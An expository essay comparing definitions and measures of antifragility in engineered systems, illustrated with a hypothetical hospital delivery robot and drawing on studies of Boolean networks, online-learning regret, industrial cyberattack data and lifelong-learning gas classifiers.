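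Suppose the delivery robot has to take medicines from the pharmacy to a ward. At first its planner can only drive along one floor, so it has one plan, which goes through the main corridor. When builders close the corridor, the robot has no plan left. Its software then makes a hidden action visible, calling the lift. On its next trip the robot has two plans:

| Plan | Before the closure | After the closure |
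|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | Fragile | Resilient, because the robot can turn back and take the lift |
| Basement | Not available | Robust, because it avoids the corridor |

The robot's strength has risen from one plan to two, which helps the hospital because a closure no longer prevents the delivery. The robot also passes the test in *Beyond Resilience* because it now does better in the same disturbance.

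But the number of plans is a poor guide to how much the hospital has gained. If the basement has two lifts and three passages, and each lift connects to each passage, the robot gains six plans instead of one, for a total of seven. If all seven pass through the same fire door, one fault there still leaves the robot stranded. A robot that learned to get through the main corridor in half the time would still have only one plan. The count is also infinite unless it excludes needless detours, because a robot could circle the pharmacy any number of times before leaving.

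Mujumdar and colleagues' own reasons for hiding actions also count against this measure. A planner with fewer actions finds plans faster, and each extra action may need more sensors and motors. If more plans always made a system stronger, making every action visible from the start would be best.

Under their formal definition, which doesn't use the count, a system is antifragile to a set of disturbances if being fragile to them implies that it eventually becomes robust or resilient. This is closer to what a hospital wants, but any system that was never fragile satisfies it automatically. The robust robot, which barely slows when the corridor closes and never learns anything, therefore qualifies as antifragile. The definition also doesn't require the disturbance to cause the improvement, so a fragile robot could satisfy it because a technician enabled the lift on an afternoon with no disturbances.

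The paper's case study suggests a more useful gain. A wheeled robot on a five-by-six grid slides off its path on an oil spill, where its ordinary moves and turns no longer work. It identifies the spill from camera images, which makes two smaller, more precise movements available, and uses them to get out. On a later mission it can cross a known spill on purpose if that route is more efficient, and it could use the same movements on ice or slippery sand. A warehouse operator would value the more efficient route even if no new spill occurred. However, the example only illustrates the design, and Mujumdar and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet quantified any improvement in performance.

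### Systems that change their own specification

Giving a robot more plans does not change its job, but the computer scientist Vincenzo De Florio allows the job to change too. In *On Resilient Behaviors in Computational Systems and Environments*, De Florio (2015) defines a computer system's identity as its compliance with its specification, including quality-of-service requirements. He distinguishes three kinds of system by how they affect that identity.

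An elastic system fails beyond a fixed limit, its yielding point, which its designers choose in advance. An entelechy, a word De Florio takes from Aristotle, adjusts its yielding point to the conditions it expects, to try to preserve its identity. An antifragile system changes its identity in ways that systematically improve its fit with its environment.

His example is software that sends messages over an unreliable line. An elastic version always sends the same number of copies of each packet of data, which wastes capacity when the line is good and fails when the line is bad enough. An entelechy predicts how unreliable the line will be and sends just enough copies, plus a small safety margin. An antifragile version learns to change its own method. It might learn to mix packets from different messages, which would let it tolerate a worse line while using fewer resources. But mixing makes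 arrival times irregular, which would spoil a video call, though not a file transfer.

A delivery robot might learn to wait until it has boxes for several neighbouring wards and deliver them all in one round. It would make more deliveries an hour and use less battery, but the deliveries would arrive at irregular times. This would hardly affect the laundry, but a laboratory waiting for a blood sample would no longer get the service the hospital bought the robot to provide. Grassi and colleagues rule out this kind of change by holding the requirements fixed. De Florio accepts it as a consequence of his definition and warns that antifragile systems may drift outside their specifications, a risk he connects with Stephen Hawking's warnings about artificial intelligence.

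He also points out that an antifragile system still has a yielding point and isn't necessarily more resilient than an elastic one. In a power cut, the robot that groups its deliveries would stop, while an elastic robot with a large enough battery would keep going.

De Florio gives a formula for fit. In its simplest form, supply is the number of changing conditions that a system can monitor minus the number that its environment is currently changing, and

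fit = 1/(1 + supply) if supply is zero or more, and −∞ otherwise

Following his example, suppose the robot can monitor barriers, crowds, wet floors and lift faults.

| Conditions changing | Supply | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 | 1 |
| Two of the four | 2 | 1/3 |
| One of the four | 3 | 1/4 |
| All four and one that the robot can't detect | −1 | −∞ |

The infinite penalty reflects how seriously De Florio takes a failure to meet the specification. But the formula also lowers the fit score for every spare ability. On a quiet night, when only the crowds change, the robot could raise its fit from 1/4 to 1 by switching off its sensors for barriers, wet floors and lift faults. De Florio wants systems to switch abilities on and off according to the conditions they predict, which would save power here. A hospital would still rather leave the sensors on in case of an unexpected spill.

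The problem is clearer in De Florio's second, deliberately simplified example, where a miner who can't smell poisonous gas takes 100 canaries underground and watches how many die. If f canaries have died, the miner estimates the supply as 50 − f. The fit is 1/51, or about 0.02, when every canary is alive, 1/2 when 49 have died, and the maximum, 1, when 50 have died. The fit therefore improves as the mine fills with gas and the miner's danger grows, until one more death drops it to the lowest possible value. De Florio suggests that another version of the formula could count a limited surplus as a perfect fit, which would leave room for a safety margin.

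He adds a stricter definition for computers. A computationally antifragile system must estimate its own risk of failing its specification, improve its fit steadily whenever the environment is stable, develop its planning through machine learning, and remember what it has learned. Such a system can therefore improve without a disturbance.

*Antifragility == Elasticity ++ Resilience ++ Machine Learning* (De Florio, 2014) describes a system that relies on simple monitoring while conditions are safe. When conditions become unsafe, the system builds more detailed models, tries different responses and ranks the results for next time. It should learn more about handling disturbances as it meets more of them. De Florio put this forward as a conjecture and left simulations to future work.

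### Complexity in networks of switches

Gershenson and his colleagues wanted a measure of antifragility that is simple to calculate, and developed one using random Boolean networks, which biologists use to model how genes switch one another on and off. Such a network has N nodes, each either 0 or 1. At every step, each node updates its value by a fixed, randomly chosen rule that depends on K nodes, which may include itself. Most networks with one input per node are ordered and soon almost stop changing, while most with three or more are chaotic and keep changing almost everywhere. Networks with two inputs per node are typically critical, meaning between order and chaos.

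Pineda, Kim and Gershenson (2018), in *A Novel Antifragility Measure Based on Satisfaction*, start with how variable each node is. If a node spends a share p₀ of the time at 0 and p₁ at 1, its variability is

E = −(p₀ log₂ p₀ + p₁ log₂ p₁)

This is 0 for a node that never changes and 1 for a node that spends equal time in each state. If Ē is the average over all nodes, the complexity of the network is

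C = 4Ē(1 − Ē)

Complexity reaches its maximum of 1 when Ē is one half, which represents a balance between change and regularity. This happens when each node spends about 89% of its time in one state.

The researchers then run the network again from the same starting state, but flip X randomly chosen nodes every O steps. The size of the disturbance is the average share of nodes flipped per step:

Δx = X/(N × O)

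If C₀ is the complexity without the flips and C the complexity with them, the score is

φ = −(C − C₀) × Δx

A network is antifragile if its score is negative, fragile if it is positive, and robust if it is near zero. C − C₀ is the change in "satisfaction", the degree to which the network achieves its goal.

In one of the paper's examples, a network has 20 nodes with two inputs each, and the researchers flip two nodes at every step, a disturbance of size 2/20 = 0.1. The network scored −0.0958 because its complexity rose by 0.958, almost the whole range of the scale. A network with three inputs per node scored 0.0388 under the same disturbance because its complexity fell by 0.388.

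A network can score as antifragile without doing anything useful with the flips. Suppose a hospital parks 20 robots for the night with their status lights off. A wiring fault turns on two lights at random every second, and each goes off a second later unless the fault picks it again. Before the fault, the lights never changed, so the complexity was 0. Now each light is on 10% of the time, which gives Ē = 0.469 and C = 0.996. The lights score −0.0996, slightly more antifragile than the network in the paper, although the flickering does nothing useful for the hospital.

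Pineda and colleagues tested 50 networks of 100 nodes for each number of inputs per node from one to five. Ordered networks were the most antifragile. Critical networks were antifragile under small disturbances but became fragile when the researchers flipped more than about 20 nodes at every step. Chaotic networks were never antifragile. According to the paper, ordered networks did best because their complexity was lowest before the flips and usually highest afterwards.

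*Temporal, Structural, and Functional Heterogeneities Extend Criticality and Antifragility* gives three example networks in which the effect of random flips depends on how the network behaves beforehand. The network with one input per node had a complexity of 0.05, so it could gain up to 0.95. The one with two inputs already had 0.87 and could gain at most 0.13. The one with five inputs had 0.31 and so had room to gain, but it already changed too much, and random flips would add to the change. In the same study, some networks with three or four inputs per node could be antifragile if their nodes differed in their number of connections, speed and rules. The highest scores still came from uniform, ordered networks.

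Pineda and colleagues also concluded that frequent disturbances produce the most antifragility. This follows partly from their formula, which multiplies the change in complexity by the size of the disturbance. If flips every ten steps raised complexity as much as flips at every step, the score would still be ten times smaller.

They also applied the measure to models of seven biological systems. With flips at every step, the models of a type of immune cell, the mammalian cell cycle, heart development and gut metabolism were antifragile. The model of the plant cell cycle was fragile, while those of cell death signalling and tumour invasion were robust to small disturbances and fragile to larger ones. With less frequent flips, all seven were antifragile under some conditions. The immune cell model was the most antifragile, which the researchers took as a sign that their measure captures what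 makes the immune system a standard example of antifragility. The parked robots weaken that argument, since they would score well too, and the measure doesn't test whether a body handles its next infection better.

The researchers say they set complexity as the goal "arbitrarily" and that other systems could use performance or fitness instead. A hospital could count deliveries, which would make the measure much more relevant to it, but it would have to decide how long to count. The antifragile robot didn't make up its losses from the first closure until 5:30 p.m., so it is fragile if the count stops at 3 p.m. and antifragile if the count stops at 9 p.m.

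### Regret that grows more and more slowly

Complexity has no connection with the quality of a robot's decisions, whereas the next definition depends on nothing else. Jin (2024), in *Preparing for Black Swans*, starts from online learning, a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm makes one decision at a time and finds out the cost afterwards. Its dynamic regret is its total cost minus the total cost of a comparison sequence of decisions, such as the best one in hindsight:

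R = Σ ℓₜ(aₜ) − Σ ℓₜ(uₜ)

Here aₜ is the algorithm's decision at step t, uₜ is the comparison decision, and ℓₜ gives the loss from each. The comparison is called dynamic because its decisions may change over time.

Let V measure how much the environment varies, for example by adding up the changes in the comparison decisions. Jin calls a system order-K antifragile if

R = h(V)

for every comparison sequence that stays constant within blocks of K steps. The function h has to be strictly concave and never larger than V. Put simply, regret may rise as the environment becomes more variable, but it has to rise more and more slowly. A smaller K makes the test harder, and when K is 1 the best decision can change at every step. A concave curve is the desirable shape here because regret is a cost.

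Suppose a robot has to choose between two corridors without seeing which is quicker. Each trip through the slower corridor costs 1 and each trip through the quicker one costs nothing, so regret is the number of bad trips, and V is the number of times the quicker corridor changes. A reactive robot always takes the corridor that was quicker last time and makes one bad trip after each change. A learning robot discovers that the changes follow visiting hours and staff shifts, and anticipates more and more of them. With made-up figures in which its regret is the square root of V, the two robots compare like this:

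| Changes | Bad trips, reactive robot | Bad trips, learning robot | Bad trips per change, learning robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 400 | 400 | 20 | 0.05 |

The reactive robot's regret grows in a straight line with the number of changes, so only the learning robot is antifragile by this definition. A hospital would prefer the learning robot, but even that robot makes four times as many bad trips with 400 changes as with 25, and would make none if the quicker corridor never changed. It copes well with variability but benefits only when the variability is uneven. If the same curve applies to each week separately, a week with no changes and a week with 400 lead to 20 bad trips in total, while two weeks with 200 changes each lead to about 28.

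Regret also leaves out delays that the robot can't avoid. If both corridors jam and every trip takes 40 minutes, the best possible sequence of decisions takes just as long, so the regret is zero. Regret is therefore useful for judging the robot's decisions, but it doesn't measure how long patients wait for their medicines. The definition also excludes the best possible robot. A robot with a camera that always shows the quicker corridor can take that corridor every time, so its regret stays at zero however often the corridors change. The definition requires a strictly concave curve, and a flat line isn't strictly concave. Allowing zero regret as a special case would fix this.

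A more fundamental difficulty is that no algorithm can meet the definition in the worst case, as Jin acknowledges. Imagine that a coin toss before each trip decides which corridor is quicker. Whatever rule the robot follows, it will choose the slower corridor on about half its trips. The quicker corridor also changes on about half of them, so the robot makes about one bad trip per change, however long it practises. Mathematicians have proved more general limits of this kind. One that Jin cites says that over T steps, regret in the worst case must be at least proportional to

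√(T(1 + V))

If the best decision keeps changing at a steady rate, the variability V grows in proportion to T. This lower limit on regret then grows in proportion to V, so regret can't keep growing more slowly than variability.

Jin replies that real environments are seldom this unpredictable. Physical systems tend to change smoothly, and many apparent changes come from a few hidden conditions that recur. A hospital might have only a handful of traffic patterns, such as those during visiting hours, shift changes and cleaning. Once a robot can recognise them all, frequent switching between them has little effect on its performance. Hospitals could also make the changes easier to predict by installing more sensors.

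But these assumptions conflict with the purpose of the definition. Jin wants machine learning to cope with "black swans", Taleb's term for rare and unforeseen events with large effects, and recognises that assuming smooth or predictable changes may exclude those events. A robot that has learned the visiting hours has no advantage when builders close both corridors for the first time. Jin proposes that systems should also practise adapting quickly to unfamiliar problems, but doesn't prove that this would produce the required curve.

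*Position*, which Jin wrote with Hyunin Lee, no longer requires a concave curve. It defines a system as antifragile if its average dynamic regret falls over time. This change brings Jin's approach much closer to the definitions based on growing resilience.

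## Does antifragility require gain from variability, learning from experience, or both?

The two-corridor robot saves time when crowds vary, but it never learns. It is therefore antifragile if antifragility means a convex response, but not if it means resilience that grows with experience. Another robot can learn from crowds and still make fewer deliveries when they vary.

### A robot that learns and still loses from variation

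A robot makes 20 deliveries an hour in empty corridors, and a crowd of size c reduces that number by 0.5c². The robot then learns to pass people more smoothly, and the reduction shrinks to 0.3c². On varied days c is either 0 or 4, with equal probability, and on steady days it is always 2.

| Deliveries per hour | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Empty corridors (c = 0) | 20 | 20 |
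| Medium crowd (c = 2) | 18 | 18.8 |
| Packed corridors (c = 4) | 12 | 15.2 |
| Average of empty and packed | 16 | 17.6 |
| Jensen gain | −2 | −1.2 |

The Jensen gain is negative in both columns, so the hospital would get more deliveries if it could spread its visitors evenly over the day. But after adapting, the robot makes 15.2 deliveries an hour in packed corridors, up from 12. That increase of 3.2 is its post-disruption gain, the adapted system's performance minus the original's under the same disturbance.

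More learning of this kind can't make the Jensen gain positive. If the crowd reduces deliveries by kc², the Jensen gain is −4k, which gets closer to zero as the robot improves but stays negative as long as crowds reduce its deliveries at all.

Two more robots complete the comparison. One always takes corridor A and never learns. The other chooses between corridors A and B, and on a trip through B it finds a shortcut that reduces the time from 10 minutes to 9.

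| | Learns | Does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from variability | Two-corridor robot that finds a short cut | Ordinary two-corridor robot |
| Does not gain from variability | Robot that learns to pass crowds | Robot that always takes corridor A |

Defining antifragility by convexity would include both robots in the top row, while defining it by growing resilience would include both in the left column. The two definitions classify the top-right and bottom-left robots differently.

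Learning from experience can even reduce the gain from variability. Before the two-corridor robot finds the short cut, its Jensen gain is 2 minutes. Afterwards it averages 9 minutes a trip on steady days and 7.5 on varied ones, a gain of 1.5. If it then found a 6-minute route through corridor B, every trip would take 6 minutes on any day, so the robot would be faster but its Jensen gain would be zero.

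*When Stress Becomes Signal* raises a similar possibility for teams of language-model agents. Its "Jensen gap" in estimated stress may shrink after a team adapts, because the team has learned to absorb the stress. Among the five arrangements in its experiment, the one that combined the answers of three independent analysts had the largest gap and the largest drop in quality, 35%.

### Why each side prefers its own property

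The best argument for convexity comes from Taleb (2012), in *Understanding is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)*. Taleb thinks historians who debate whether new technology comes from luck or directed research overlook how the possible gains from an experiment compare with its possible losses. Trial and error can't always work, because errors also crash planes and bring down buildings. It works when a failure does little harm, a success can bring a large benefit, and the experimenter can keep the successes and drop the rest. A cook who adds a spice to hummus keeps the new recipe only if it tastes better. Gerhard Domagk's research programme, which helped lead to the first antimicrobial drugs, tested dyes without much understanding of the biology.

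On this argument, learning from disturbances is worthwhile only when the payoffs are convex, so convexity is the more basic property. Benefiting from convexity also requires less understanding. Taleb and West say that doctors would benefit from knowing exactly how intermittent fasting works but don't need to, because they can tell from the response curve whether uneven eating helps. Sontag's definition also leaves out learning, since the growth rate at each dose never changes. An engineer can therefore build in the gain from the start, as with the two-corridor robot, which saves time on its first varied day without any earlier delays.

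Taleb also reports a simulation in which convex trial and error far outperforms pure knowledge. But a simulation only shows what follows from the payoffs its designer assumed. Some knowledge is also still essential, since the two-corridor robot would gain nothing without its camera.

Those who think antifragility requires learning can reply that a fixed rule helps only with the variation its designers anticipated. De Florio distinguishes four ways a system can use feedback: to steer its actions, adjust its settings, rearrange its structure without any lasting effect on what it is, or change itself permanently. He describes systems that do any of the first three as "at work to stay itself" and reserves "antifragile" for systems that change permanently to fit their surroundings better. The two-corridor robot only steers its actions, so if both corridors jam every Tuesday, it will be just as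 late each week.

Grassi and colleagues would put its rule in the lower layers of their design, which apply plans prepared in advance for changes that the designers have both a model of and data on. An antifragile system also has to deal with gaps in the data and faults in the model. *Position* goes further and treats even rapid adaptation to new conditions as only part of antifragility, because a system should also widen the range of conditions in which it can operate safely.

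This argument is strong for autonomous systems, because their designers can seldom anticipate everything that will happen to them. It is weaker for a hospital whose crowds vary in familiar ways, where a second corridor may help more than a robot that learns.

### When choice leads to learning

Option-like choice can produce learning if the system keeps what it chooses. Taleb writes the payoff from a trial as

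F(x) = max(x, 0)

where x is the result. For example, a robot might test one change to its route each night. Each change either saves 2 minutes a trip or costs 2, with equal odds. If the robot had to keep every change, the average benefit would be zero. Because it can reject the bad ones, the average benefit is (2 + 0)/2 = 1 minute. If the changes saved or cost 4 minutes, the average benefit would be 2. More varied trials therefore lead to faster improvement, and the improvement lasts.

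Taleb calls this "ratcheting up" and recommends short plans with frequent chances to change course. He notes that five one-year options in a row are worth far more than a single five-year option. The robot also gains more from making separate decisions. If it tests five changes and decides on each separately, it saves an average of 5 minutes a trip, assuming that their effects add up. If it has to accept or reject all five together, it saves only about 1.9 minutes on average, because it rejects some good changes along with bad ones.

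The ordinary two-corridor robot also makes a choice on every trip, but it would need a memory to build on earlier gains. Even then, the useful variation would come from its own experiments rather than from the crowds. The robot that passes people more smoothly might have learned to do so through many such trials, but varied crowds would still reduce the number of deliveries it makes.

### When learning leads to gain from variability

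Learning can give a robot a new option. The robot that always takes corridor A has a Jensen gain of zero. Suppose that after a 14-minute trip it explores corridor B, and from then on it picks the quicker corridor. Its Jensen gain rises to 2 minutes, and a trip that used to take 14 minutes now takes 10. The crowd-passing robot, by contrast, only learned to do the same thing better.

A system can also gain from variability over a longer period, even if its response is never convex at any one time. Ghoroghi proposes that systems can gain in this way from disturbances that reduce their capacity. This happens only if the lasting changes benefit the system more than the disturbance initially harms it.

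The crowd example shows how demanding this condition is. Suppose the robot learns only from packed corridors and one packed hour is enough. In steady medium crowds, it never learns and loses 2 deliveries an hour. When empty and packed hours alternate, it loses an average of 4 an hour at first and 2.4 after learning. Even after learning from the variation, it makes fewer deliveries than it would in steady crowds.

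If learning instead reduced the loss from a crowd to 0.2c², the robot would lose an average of 1.6 deliveries an hour in alternating crowds, 0.4 fewer than in steady ones. It would lose 4 more deliveries in its first empty hour and first packed hour than in two steady hours, and would make these up over the next ten hours. In general, alternating crowds are better in the long run only if learning removes more than half of the loss, because they double the average of c² from 4 to 8. If the robot could learn just as well from medium crowds, steady conditions would always be better.

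Even this improved robot has a Jensen gain of −0.8, because with its new skill it would lose only 0.8 deliveries an hour in steady crowds. So it gains from variability over its whole history, but not when measured at a single stage of its learning. Ghoroghi leaves open how large shocks can be before the response over several periods stops being convex.

### Requiring both

Stephen Flowerday, Mauricio Papa and Ethan Flowerday, who wrote *Beyond Resilience*, call a system antifragile only if it both gains from variability and improves after a disturbance. They write U(θ, s) for the performance of a system with configuration θ under a disturbance s. S is a disturbance that varies, and Φ is the process that adapts the system. Their equations are:

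∂²U(θ, s)/∂s² > 0

J(θ, S) = E[U(θ, S)] − U(θ, E[S])

G(θ, s) = U(Φ(θ, s), s) − U(θ, s)

The top line means that the response curve bends upward. The Jensen gain J and the post-disruption gain G must both be positive over a limited range of disturbances. Unlike the Dagstuhl definition, this one doesn't require the system to improve itself, because in industrial plants engineers usually make and document the adaptation.

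Flowerday and colleagues add the condition on G because a system with a convex response may never improve. They also want to exclude systems that survive by using themselves up, such as a heat shield that burns away to protect a spacecraft. They keep the condition on J because they hold that antifragility should mean more than survival, and that disorder has to improve the response.

They also arrange systems in a single progression from fragile through reliable, robust and resilient to antifragile. This is hard to reconcile with two separate conditions, because the robot that learns to pass crowds has both the concave response they associate with fragile systems and the improvement they associate with antifragile ones.

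The paper's worked example has a similar difficulty. The stress ε is equally likely to take any value from −0.5 to 0.5, and performance is

Before adaptation: U₀ = 1 − 0.3ε²

After adaptation: U₁ = 1 + 0.2ε²

The average of ε² is 1/12, so the Jensen gain is −0.3/12 = −0.025 before adaptation and 0.2/12 ≈ 0.017 afterwards. The post-disruption gain is 0.5ε², which is positive for any nonzero stress.

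Whether this system is antifragile depends on which configuration's Jensen gain is used. The paper states that θ is "the same original system configuration" in all three equations. That configuration has a Jensen gain of −0.025, so the example fails the paper's criterion. It passes only if J refers to the adapted configuration. The choice also affects the result for the robots. In this table, a post-disruption gain counts as positive if the system does better under some disturbances and worse under none.

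| System | Jensen gain before | Jensen gain after | Largest post-disruption gain | Passes if J is for the original | Passes if J is for the adapted system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | −0.025 | 0.017 | 0.125 | No | Yes |
| Robot that learns to pass crowds | −2 | −1.2 | 3.2 deliveries an hour | No | No |
| Two-corridor robot, 9-minute short cut | 2 | 1.5 | 1 minute | Yes | Yes |
| Two-corridor robot, 6-minute route | 2 | 0 | 4 minutes | Yes | No |

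Using the original configuration excludes every system that starts out fragile and learns to gain from variability, which is the change the worked example describes. But using the adapted configuration excludes a robot that has learned so well that variation no longer matters. Flowerday and colleagues probably intended the adapted configuration, and they could make this explicit by replacing θ with Φ(θ, s) in the formula for J.

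Their formula for G needs a similar correction. It uses the same s for the event that prompts the adaptation and the event that tests it. But they say that engineers shouldn't tune the adaptation to the particular event that prompted it, and their example uses a separate test stress.

A hospital would learn more from seeing the two gains separately than from a combined verdict of "not antifragile". For the robot that learns to pass crowds, the Jensen gain of −1.2 is a reason to spread visitors over the day, and the post-disruption gain of 3.2 shows that the robot benefited from its experience in crowds.

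Flowerday and colleagues also propose an Antifragility Score, which adds two more quantities:

ΔS = susceptibility before adaptation − susceptibility after

ΔT = recovery time in the first disturbance − recovery time in a later, comparable one

Score = w₁J + w₂G + w₃ΔS + w₄ΔT

The score is a weighted combination of four quantities put on a common scale, with weights that add up to 1. To use it, engineers record normal operation, apply a limited disturbance, document the change they make, apply a comparable disturbance and calculate the four quantities again.

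A weighted sum lets a good result on one quantity make up for a bad result on another. With equal weights and made-up values of −0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, a system scores 0.3 even though its Jensen gain is negative. The paper's procedure ends by classifying the system from its score, so it could give a favourable result for a system that fails the criterion. It would be safer to use the score only to compare systems that already meet both conditions.

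### Fourteen attacks on an industrial test system

Flowerday and colleagues did not have the data to calculate a full score for a real system. Instead, they used public data to test two things the score would depend on. The first was whether fragility differs between industries. They selected 10,589 cyber incidents in seven industries from a larger database. In utilities, transport and manufacturing, 65.3% of the incidents were partly or wholly disruptive, compared with 46.8% in finance, healthcare, information and public administration. They call this a difference in "fragility burden". However, these percentages show what kinds of attack each industry suffers, not whether harm grows disproportionately with the size of an attack, so they provide little evidence about fragility in Taleb's sense.

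They then asked whether anyone could measure a disturbance in the readings of an industrial control system. Their data came from a test system that includes real control hardware, and covered 65 useful channels of readings and 14 attacks lasting 56 to 628 seconds each. For each second, the researchers calculated how far the readings were from normal. The attacks had a measurable effect, since 37.1% of the distances during attacks were above a level that only 5% exceeded in normal operation.

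The readings also deviated less from normal as the attacks went on. The Spearman correlation between the order of the attacks and the average deviation was −0.688, where −1 would mean that every attack caused a smaller deviation than the one before. If order made no difference, a correlation at least this strong would occur about seven times in a thousand (p = 0.007).

Flowerday and colleagues do not count this as adaptive gain, although it looks like learning. The data don't identify the type of each attack, so the later attacks may have been milder or affected fewer channels. The system's behaviour after attacks didn't consistently move back towards normal. No adaptation was recorded, and nobody repeated the same attack after an adaptation. Similarly, if a delivery robot lost fewer deliveries at each of 14 corridor closures, it might have learned better detours, or the builders might have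 moved on to quieter corridors.

Smaller deviations do not necessarily mean better performance. A plant's readings could stay close to normal while it made a worse product, and a large deviation could come from a controller making a necessary correction. To calculate a post-disruption gain, the researchers would need to measure how well the plant did its job and repeat the same attack after a known change.

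## Improvement compared with what? Problems in measuring antifragility

Repeating the same attack after a known change would show whether the change helped against that attack. Finding out whether the earlier attacks had made the plant better, or whether another plant would cope better still, would take different comparisons. A system can look antifragile in one comparison and not in another.

### One robot and four baselines

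Suppose the delivery robot has been through two corridor closures and makes 16 deliveries an hour during the third. An engineer could compare that with any of these made-up figures:

| Baseline | Deliveries per hour | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| The same robot during its first closure | 12 | +4 |
| Its original software, restored from a backup, during the third closure | 14 | +2 |
| An identical robot that worked as long in a wing without closures, then met the third closure | 17 | −1 |
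| A rival make of robot during the third closure | 19 | −3 |

The robot's gain of 4 deliveries over its own past has three parts. The original software makes 14 deliveries in the third closure and made only 12 in the first, so the third closure must have been easier, which accounts for 2 of the gain. Practice on ordinary trips adds 3, the margin by which the robot from the quiet wing beats the original software. The closures reduced the gain by 1, perhaps because the robot spent hours on detours while the robot in the quiet wing was learning quicker routes. So the robot has improved, but it would have improved more without the closures. It could still be antifragile under the Dagstuhl definition, which doesn't require disturbances to cause the growth in resilience, but not in Taleb's sense.

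Which baseline to use depends on the decision. A hospital choosing between makes of robot needs to compare the robot with its rival. An engineer deciding whether to leave the learning software switched on needs to compare the robot with its original version, which is also the baseline for post-disruption gain. Anyone who wants to close corridors on purpose, as practice for the robot, needs to compare it with the robot from the quiet wing.

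A robot's own past performance is the easiest baseline to get, but the least informative. *Beyond Resilience* points out that industrial operators often have only one physical system, so they can't run the old and new versions side by side. To compare them, operators would need a second control system, a change they can reverse, or a digital twin (a simulation that mirrors the real plant).

In Pineda and colleagues' networks of switches, the random flips must have caused any difference between the disturbed and undisturbed runs, because the networks follow fixed rules. But the undisturbed copy never faced a flip, so the comparison can't separate the effect of past flips from the effect of present ones.

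Results in real tests also depend on the baseline. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes measures from a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA on machines that keep learning after deployment. In one case study, two designs learned to recognise household objects, one group of objects at a time. One measure compares a design's later performance on a task with its first result on that task, and 0 means no change. Another compares the design's performance with that of a system trained on that task alone, and 1 means the two perform equally well.

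| Design | Compared with its own past | Compared with a single-task expert |
|---|---|---|
| DF-CNN | −0.44 | 1.94 |
| META-KFO | −20.81 | 2.38 |

META-KFO lost far more of what it had learned, yet it did better in the comparison with the expert. Baker and colleagues warn that a comparison with past performance measures how much a system has changed, not how well it performs.

How a system ranks against its rivals also depends on whether they are compared under stress. *When Stress Becomes Signal* compares five arrangements of language-model agents. The one that combined independent analysts gave the best answers to clean questions (0.840) and the worst to stressed ones (0.543). The simplest arrangement, a single agent, came third on clean questions and first on stressed ones.

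### Two systems and one score

The conflict between a system's past and its rivals is sharpest when one system starts badly. Here is the lowest performance of two systems in three dips:

| | First dip | Second dip | Third dip |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| System B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

A improves each time and B does not, but B's worst dip is still nearly twice as good as A's best, so a buyer would choose B.

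RESMETRIC, the software from Koenig and colleagues, would rank them the other way round. Its user picks a resilience measure, u, and the software calculates u for every dip. The degree of antifragility, α, then depends on how u changes from dip to dip:

- If u falls every time, α = 0.
- If u sometimes rises and sometimes falls, α lies between 0 and 1.
- If u never falls, α = 1 + the average rate of improvement.

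System A improves by 0.1 per dip, so it scores 1.1. For the middle case, Koenig and colleagues say that α reflects the ratio of upward to downward changes, but they give no formula. If α is the upward share of total movement, B scores 0.5, because it falls by 0.01 and rises by 0.01. If B had gone from 0.94 to 0.945 to 0.95, it would have scored 1.005, about twice as much, though no user would notice the difference. A system that rose from 0.01 to 0.02 to 0.03 would score higher than either version of B.

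### The gas classifiers

Koenig and colleagues ran into this problem with real data in their January 2025 study. Their task came from *Lifelong Self-Adaptation* (Gheibi and Weyns, 2022), in which a plant mixes chemicals to make several gases and pipes each one to the users who need it. The mixing is unreliable, so software has to identify the gas in the tank from 16 sensors before the valves open. As the sensors age and get dirty, the same gas gives different readings. Gheibi and Weyns simulated the plant but used sensor data that other researchers had collected over three years.

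Koenig and colleagues compared four classifiers:

- The offline classifier trained once and never changed.
- The online classifier kept training on the previous batch of data.
- The lifelong-learning classifier did the same, with an extra loop that checked whether the readings followed a familiar pattern. If they didn't, it asked a human operator to check the five labels it was least sure of, and retrained.
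- The ensemble, which Koenig and colleagues added, combined many simple models inside the same kind of loop.

To calculate α, RESMETRIC must first find the dips. The "max dips" method treats every stretch between two neighbouring peaks as a dip, so even a small wobble counts. The other method fits straight lines to the curve to find periods of steady accuracy, then looks for dips between them. This second method takes minutes per curve, compared with less than a second for "max dips", but it is less affected by noise and found fewer dips. For each dip, the researchers calculated the lowest accuracy, the recovery rate and the adaptive capacity. They then calculated α for each of these three measures and averaged the results.

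| Classifier | Average accuracy (Gheibi and Weyns) | Antifragility, max dips | Antifragility, fitted lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 0.35 | Highest | Highest, at almost twice its max-dips score |
| Online | 0.77 | In between | 0 |
| Lifelong learning | 0.88 | Lowest | Impossible to calculate |
| Ensemble | Not part of their study | In between | 0 |

The offline classifier never reached the researchers' 80% accuracy threshold, and it got worse over time. Both methods still ranked it as the most antifragile of the four, although it was the only one that could not learn. The lifelong-learning classifier came last by one method. By the other, it had only one dip, so there was nothing to compare that dip with.

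Koenig and colleagues call the offline result unexpected and don't explain it. One likely reason is that the recovery rate and adaptive capacity don't measure how accurate the classifier is, only the length of a dip and the ratio of the level after it to the level before. Suppose a classifier's accuracy settles at 0.50, then 0.40, 0.34 and 0.31. Its adaptive capacity rises from 0.80 to 0.85 to 0.91, so α is about 1.06 even though the classifier's accuracy keeps falling.

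The lifelong-learning classifier lacks a score for a different reason. The score is based on dips in performance, and a system that absorbs a disturbance shows no dip, so the score is least informative about the systems that cope best. It's also doubtful that the dips in this study correspond to separate disturbances, because the sensors drifted gradually. Koenig and colleagues plan to let users label the disturbances themselves.

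They conclude that the result depends strongly on the resilience measure and the dip-detection method, and that "a naive approach to antifragility might not be sufficient". They offer α as one proposal and invite others. They also say that comparisons of systems' resilience need to weight antifragility appropriately. A buyer should go further and ignore α until the system has met a minimum level of performance.

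### Gains that the disturbances did not cause

Performance can really rise for reasons other than learning from disturbances, so a better formula would not be enough to measure antifragility. The simplest reason is that the disturbances get easier, which may fully explain the improvement over the 14 attacks on the industrial test system.

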